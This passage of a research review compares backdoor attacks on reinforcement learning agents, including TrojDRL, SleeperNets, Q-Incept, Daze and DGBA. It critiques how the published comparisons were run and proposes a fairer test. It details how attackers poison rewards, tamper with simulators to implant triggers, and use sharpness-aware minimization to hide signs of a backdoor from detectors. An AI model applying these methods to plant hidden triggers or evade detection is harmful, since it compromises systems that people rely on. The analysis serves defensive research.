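With $d = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.05 if the sharpness is 10 and by 5 if it is 1,000.

Backdoor attacks widened the gap between the highest and lowest sharpness values by 635%. The same gap grew by 99% for weight size and by 19% for a measure of how many independent directions the network uses. The researchers think this happens because the agent has to learn a strong response to a rare signal from a few steps with large rewards, which causes abrupt, localised changes in the network.

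A defender could track sharpness during training and investigate sudden spikes or drops. This requires access to the network and its loss, but not a clean copy of the simulator or a trustworthy record of the agent's actions. The study didn't include such a detector, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Choosing a sharpness threshold would be difficult. Sharpness ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one backdoor task and from about −26,000 to 36,000 in another, and other causes of unusual sharpness are poorly understood. A defender would probably need clean runs of the same task for comparison.

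An attacker who controls part of the training could also hide the signal with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that steers the network towards flatter parts of the landscape. On average, SAM reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to about 2% of its former level. When the attacker began with a trained robot agent, SAM also raised the average attack success rate from 18% to 33%. Low sharpness therefore doesn't mean that the agent is safe, especially if the victim already uses SAM.

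The sharpness results also cannot establish whether changing actions makes an attack easier to detect, because all four attacks changed them. Testing this would require running the same attack with and without changed actions, at similar success rates, and comparing sharpness.

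## How the rules of comparison decide which attack wins

Each of the main attacks assumes a different attacker, so their published success rates measure different things. The table below compares these assumptions. Its last row covers DGBA, an attack on a small wheeled robot. Huang, Ye and colleagues introduced the attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026).

| Attack | Changes besides the observation | When | Reward at a poisoned step | Within the natural range? | What the attacker needs | Steps with a trigger |
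|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Rewards, executed actions | During the episode | +1 or −1 | Not always | Control of the training machine | 0.025% |
| TrojDRL, weak | Rewards | During the episode | +1 or −1 | Not always | Control of the environment | 0.025% |
| BadRL | Rewards; executed actions in the strong version | During the episode | Plus or minus the smallest positive reward | Not always | A clean simulator and the policy's gradients | 0.002–0.3% |
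| SleeperNets | Rewards | After the episode | Depends on the estimated future return | No | Access to stored episodes | Up to 0.005–0.5% |
| Q-Incept | Rewards, recorded actions | After the episode | Highest or lowest seen so far | Yes | Access to stored episodes and a trained value network | 0.05–10% |
| UNIDOOR | Rewards, recorded actions | As training proceeds | Adjusted to the agent's progress | No | Live measurements of return and attack success | 1.6–6.3% in one test |
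| Daze | Executed actions | During the episode | Unchanged | Yes | Control of the simulator | 0.3–1% |
| DGBA | The policy itself, through extra training | During fine-tuning | Unchanged | Yes | The policy's weights and training code | 5% |

*Poisoning rates are those in the main experiments.*

The last column counts only triggers, not all the altered data. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also adjust the reward just before each trigger, so an attacker who poisons 0.5% of steps may alter about 1% of the rewards. On the simulated robot Half Cheetah, Daze inserted the trigger in 1% of steps and replaced the agent's actions in another 2%.

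### The versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that SleeperNets faced

In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues compared their attack with a version of TrojDRL that doesn't force actions and a version of BadRL that uses a hand-made trigger. TrojDRL changes observations and rewards in the same way whether or not it forces actions, so leaving out forced actions makes it easier to compare the reward rules. Any backdoor attack can also use a tuned trigger, so giving one only to BadRL would have mixed the effect of the trigger with that of the rewards.

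But the comparison can't show that SleeperNets beats the strong version of TrojDRL. The gap could be narrower in Highway Merge, where forcing the target action would give the attacker more examples to reward.

The SleeperNets attacker already has access to the agent's actions, but Rathbun and colleagues still exclude the strong version of TrojDRL from the comparison, mainly because of their untested belief that altered actions are easier to detect.

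Rathbun and colleagues fill part of the gap in their paper on Daze, where they compared SleeperNets with the strong version of TrojDRL, which forces actions, at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and with no stated limit on rewards. SleeperNets still came first on Frogger and Pacman, but by less than five percentage points. None of the group's three papers reports results for the strong version of TrojDRL on Car Racing, or on Highway Merge with unlimited rewards, where SleeperNets had its largest leads.

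The same table gives TrojDRL 88.2% on Q\*bert and 98.5% on Breakout. Both figures and their standard deviations are identical to the SleeperNets results for TrojDRL without forced actions, at $c = 1$ and a tenth of the poisoning rate. They may be old results carried over by mistake, so they are poor evidence about forced actions.

BadRL lost more than TrojDRL did because it depends heavily on its tuned trigger at low poisoning rates. Its weak results in SleeperNets are therefore weak evidence about the full attack. The reduced version lacks BadRL's most useful component but still needs a clean simulator to find the most damaging states, which is one of the attack's most demanding requirements. The description covers only the change of trigger, so it is unclear whether this version forced actions.

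Rathbun and colleagues did not test the full BadRL attack in their 2025 paper on Q-Incept, partly because of this result, in which BadRL without its tuned trigger had often done worse than TrojDRL. They also argued that trigger tuning was a separate question.

### Six settings against two

Rathbun and colleagues tried TrojDRL and BadRL at two values of the reward constant $c$, and SleeperNets at two values of $c$ and three values of $\alpha$, the share of the future return that the attacker subtracts. The main results give each attack's best attempt in each environment, chosen from six attempts for SleeperNets and two for each of the others.

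The extra attempts explain little of the difference in attack success. With $\alpha = 1$ and the higher $c$, SleeperNets reached at least 99.3% success in all six environments, so it didn't need a different $\alpha$ for each one.

The rules of comparison may matter more for benign return. On Breakout, all six settings had a success rate of 100%, so the best attempt was the one with the highest return. Returns at those settings ranged from 90.7% to 100% of a clean agent's, and the main table reports 100%, compared with 97.7% for TrojDRL.

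Luck alone could put the best of six attempts roughly 4 points ahead of the best of two. Suppose all settings are equally good, and chance moves a three-run average up or down with a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, the best of two attempts would then be about 3.4 points above the true value, and the best of six about 7.6 points above it. This difference is larger than SleeperNets' lead on Breakout, but it couldn't explain the 70-point lead on Car Racing.

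The tuning favoured the older attacks in one respect. Rathbun and colleagues chose most values of $c$, and the poisoning rates, near the points where TrojDRL and BadRL began to fail or to damage normal play. But they tested only two values of $c$ on Car Racing. TrojDRL mostly failed at the lower one and ruined the agent's driving at the higher one, so a value in between might have given a better balance.

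### The ranking once rewards must stay in range

Four environments appear in both the 2024 paper on SleeperNets and the 2025 paper on Q-Incept. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues required every attack to keep its rewards within the range the agent had already received.

| Environment | SleeperNets, 2024 | TrojDRL, 2024 (actions left alone) | SleeperNets, 2025 | TrojDRL, 2025 (forced actions) | Q-Incept, 2025 | Poisoning rate, 2024 → 2025 |
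|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 100% | 0.03% → 0.3% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 0.03% → 0.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 61.6% | 0.5% → 10% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 0.5% → 0.1% |

*Attack success rate with unlimited rewards (2024) and bounded rewards (2025), at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested in 2025.*

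SleeperNets came first in all four environments in 2024. A year later it tied with Q-Incept on Breakout and came second in the other three.

The 2024 and 2025 results aren't a controlled comparison because several settings changed between them. The poisoning rates changed, and the later version of TrojDRL also forced actions. The target action on Breakout changed from moving right to doing nothing. On Safety Car, the trigger changed from four false distance readings to a separate yes-or-no input. The 2024 results average three training runs, and the 2025 results average five.

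A lower poisoning rate can't explain why SleeperNets failed on Highway Merge, because the 2025 rate was twenty times higher. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the task is hard for every attack because its rewards are always positive, so the attacker can't penalise disobedience. The agent also learns quickly, and a crash ends the episode.

The drop on Safety Car is harder to interpret because the attacker poisoned only a fifth as many steps. The average of 87% also has a standard deviation of 29 points, which four perfect runs and one at about 35% would produce. The limit on rewards, the lower poisoning rate or chance could explain one bad run.

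For Q\*bert, Rathbun and colleagues' paper on Daze offers a closer match, because it used the same target action, poisoning rate, patch, number of runs and length of training as the 2025 paper. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in the Daze paper, compared with 55.6% under bounded rewards. This is much better evidence that the limit on rewards caused the drop, although $c$ also differed.

Q-Incept also succeeds on Q\*bert without the higher rate. At 0.03%, the rate in the 2024 paper, Rathbun and colleagues measured 98.3% success with bounded rewards, nearly matching SleeperNets' result with unbounded rewards. At 0.01%, success fell to 21.1%.

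### A setting that may have handicapped SleeperNets

In the 2025 comparison, Rathbun and colleagues gave SleeperNets $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ everywhere, to make its changes to rewards as large as possible. But a large change doesn't guarantee a large difference in reward between actions after clipping, so it's unclear whether these settings were the best ones for SleeperNets.

Suppose rewards must stay between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the next state has a value of 6 whichever action the agent takes. SleeperNets sets the reward to 1 − 5.94 = −4.94 for the target action and −1 − 5.94 = −6.94 for any other. Clipping turns both into 0, so the agent gets the same reward whether or not it takes the target action. With $\alpha = 0$ and a large $c$, the clipped rewards would be 1 for the target action and 0 for any other.

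This follows from the published formula, but the effect may be smaller in practice. SleeperNets still reached 100% on Breakout, so some signal must have remained. Early in training, for instance, state values may be low enough for the two rewards to differ. But the paper reports no bounded runs with $\alpha = 0$, so its results may understate what an attacker could achieve by editing finished episodes without changing actions.

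Using a single setting was less likely to hurt TrojDRL's results than Q-Incept's, because TrojDRL's attacker used $c = 100$, which clipping always turns into the highest or lowest reward seen. For Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues chose separately for different environments how often to update the value network and when to start poisoning.

### Daze: an attack without access to rewards

SleeperNets treats control over rewards as required and control over actions as optional. The reverse can be true for an attacker who publishes a simulator, because the simulator controls what happens to each action, while the victim's own code may compute the rewards.

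Daze is designed for this attacker. As Rathbun and colleagues describe it, the attack works as follows:

1. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation.
2. If the agent responds with an action close enough to the target, the simulator returns the same observation without the trigger and doesn't advance. The agent then chooses again as if nothing had happened.
3. Otherwise, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses, and marks the observations during most of that time.

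The number of random steps is the size of the agent's error multiplied by a constant $k$, rounded up. The main experiments use $k = 8$, so any wrong action in an Atari game leads to eight random steps. On a robot, an action that misses the target by 0.5 in its worst component leads to four random steps, and one that misses by 1.5 leads to twelve.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the target action when the trigger appears and also performs the original task optimally. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. This may not hold in Breakout, where a few random moves often do no harm while the ball is far away. Against a DQN agent at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze reached only 74% on Breakout, compared with 97% on Q\*bert.

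With PPO, Daze reached 97.6% to 99.9% on four Atari games, slightly below SleeperNets' 100%. The differences were much larger on continuous tasks:

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, forced actions | SleeperNets | Clean agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% / 1,628 | 20.3% / 604 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% / 2,322 | 25.6% / 985 | 7.5% / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% / −5.1 | 65.5% / −15.8 | 0% / −5.3 | −5.4 |
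| Intersection | 92.3% / 227 | 65.5% / 224 | 99.8% / 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% / 393 | 5.4% / 375 | 74.5% / 404 | 441 |

*Attack success rate / benign return in simulation. In Intersection, a wheeled robot waits for another before crossing. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table.*

The formal objective is the average distance from the target, but an action counts as a hit in these success rates if every component is within 0.2 of the target.

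A backdoor can therefore succeed without access to rewards, and assuming that an attacker can change rewards is not always the weaker assumption. The ranking of the older attacks also differed between robots. TrojDRL with forced actions beat SleeperNets on the first three, while SleeperNets had the higher success rate on the other two.

### How far to trust the baselines in the Daze experiments

Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the older attacks to continuous actions, and their choices may have affected the results. They made the false reward proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target. As printed, the formula would reward the agent more for being further away, so it presumably lacks a minus sign. With that sign, the highest reward under the static rule is 0, when the action matches the target exactly, whereas the original TrojDRL gives a bonus.

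Ma and colleagues' tests in *Angel or Demon* suggest that such choices matter. They also used Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah, but in a different simulator, PyBullet. Their version of TrojDRL nearly always succeeded on the three robots, whereas its success rate in the Daze experiments was only 20% to 66%, even with more poisoning and a looser tolerance. The two sets of tasks share names but differ in their physics and rewards, so the adapted reward rule may not be the only cause. Still, the two papers could lead readers to opposite conclusions about how well TrojDRL works on these robots.

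The Daze comparison leaves out UNIDOOR, which was tested on the same three robots. Rathbun and colleagues cite UNIDOOR but compare Daze with TrojDRL and SleeperNets, neither of which was designed for continuous actions.

Daze also tampered with more steps than its rivals. Besides the steps with triggers, it added random actions to between 0.12% of steps on Q\*bert and 2.3% on Intersection. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge this but say that raising the poisoning rate of the other attacks didn't help those attacks and often damaged normal performance. Lengthening Daze's punishment from $k = 1$ to $k = 8$ raised its success rate on Hopper from 40% to 92% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

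The paper also differs from SleeperNets on detection. In 2024, three of the paper's four authors called altered actions easier to detect than altered rewards. The 2026 paper describes reward poisoning as much easier to detect than Daze, because rewards are single numbers that a defender can check. Random actions, however, could pass for domain randomization, the common practice of varying a simulator so that robots learn to cope with the real world.

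Both claims can be true, since the first attacker has broken into a training machine and the second controls the simulator. But each claim favours its own paper's attack, and neither paper tests a detector. Daze may leave its own traces, because the environment stays still for one step when the agent obeys the trigger, and a victim could look for that.

### Controlling only part of the observation

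Most of these experiments let the attacker place a trigger anywhere in the agent's observation, which may be impossible on a real robot. Huang and colleagues tested attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that used a camera and 36 laser distance readings to reach a goal. Their attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but couldn't affect the distance readings, so it couldn't have used the false readings that served as the Safety Car trigger in SleeperNets.

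The same patch can therefore appear alongside very different distance readings, and the robot may not respond to it consistently. To deal with this, DGBA trains an image generator to produce many versions of the patch. It also varies their size, brightness and angle, and poisons the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

| Attack | PPO agent | TRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| DGBA | 83.5% / 89.1% | 76.3% / 90.7% |
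| BadRL | 57.0% / 87.3% | 46.5% / 88.2% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% / 85.6% | 43.9% / 82.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% / 88.7% | 11.9% / 87.9% |
| No attack | – / 91.1% | – / 93.4% |

*Attack success rate / share of trials without the patch in which the physical robot reached its goal. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO.*

SleeperNets came first in every environment in 2024 but last in Huang and colleagues' comparison of four attacks. All four used the same poisoning rate and image variations, but only DGBA had a generated trigger, and its lead depends on that trigger. When Huang and colleagues replaced the trigger with a single fixed patch, DGBA's success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%, below BadRL's 57.0%.

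DGBA's attacker can also train the policy directly, which the other attackers can't do. After each normal PPO update, the algorithm trains the policy to give the target command when the patch is present, although Huang and colleagues say that the attacker can only insert triggers into a small part of the training data. Direct training requires control of the training code. An attacker with that much control would have little reason to alter rewards, because it wouldn't need to make the target action look rewarding.

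### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would assume one kind of attacker and give every attack the same access. For example, an intruder who can edit finished episodes could apply the reward rules of TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept to the same stored steps. Any difference in results would come from the rules rather than from when the attacker intervened. Attacks by a simulator's publisher, who has different access, would need a separate test.

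Researchers should run each attack both with and without reward bounds, retuning it for each case, and use the same trigger, target action and part of the observation throughout. They should count every altered observation, reward and action in the poisoning rate, and test several rates, because an attack that fails at 0.5% may work at 2.5%.

The victim's training method needs to stay the same too. Ma and colleagues found that layer normalization, a common way to stabilise a network, lowered attack success by about 9% on average when the attacker poisoned training from the start. Limiting the size of the network's weights lowered it by about 17% when the attacker began with a trained agent. Their study comes closest to testing different attacks under the same conditions, but every attack in it changed actions.

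Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each attack, then measuring each attack's chosen setting on fresh training runs. Three runs are too few when results vary as much as they do here. If success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two attacks has a standard error of about 24 points with three runs per attack, and about 9 points with twenty.

The researchers should also choose the detectors before the test and fix each one's false alarm rate. One detector could check the reward range, and another could compare the actions the agent chose with those the environment executed. An attack's score would be how often it both implants the backdoor and escapes detection. The researchers should report results for each detector separately, since one may catch an attack that the other misses.

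Finally, the test should run each reward rule with actions left alone, with actions forced, and with actions rewritten. Forcing has to happen during the episode, so the attacker in this part of the test would need access at both stages. Three reward rules, three ways of treating actions, and rewards with and without bounds make 18 combinations, or 360 runs per task at twenty runs each. A run of Highway Merge in the 2025 paper took 100,000 steps, so all 360 runs would take 36 million steps, fewer than the 40 million in a single run of Pacman.
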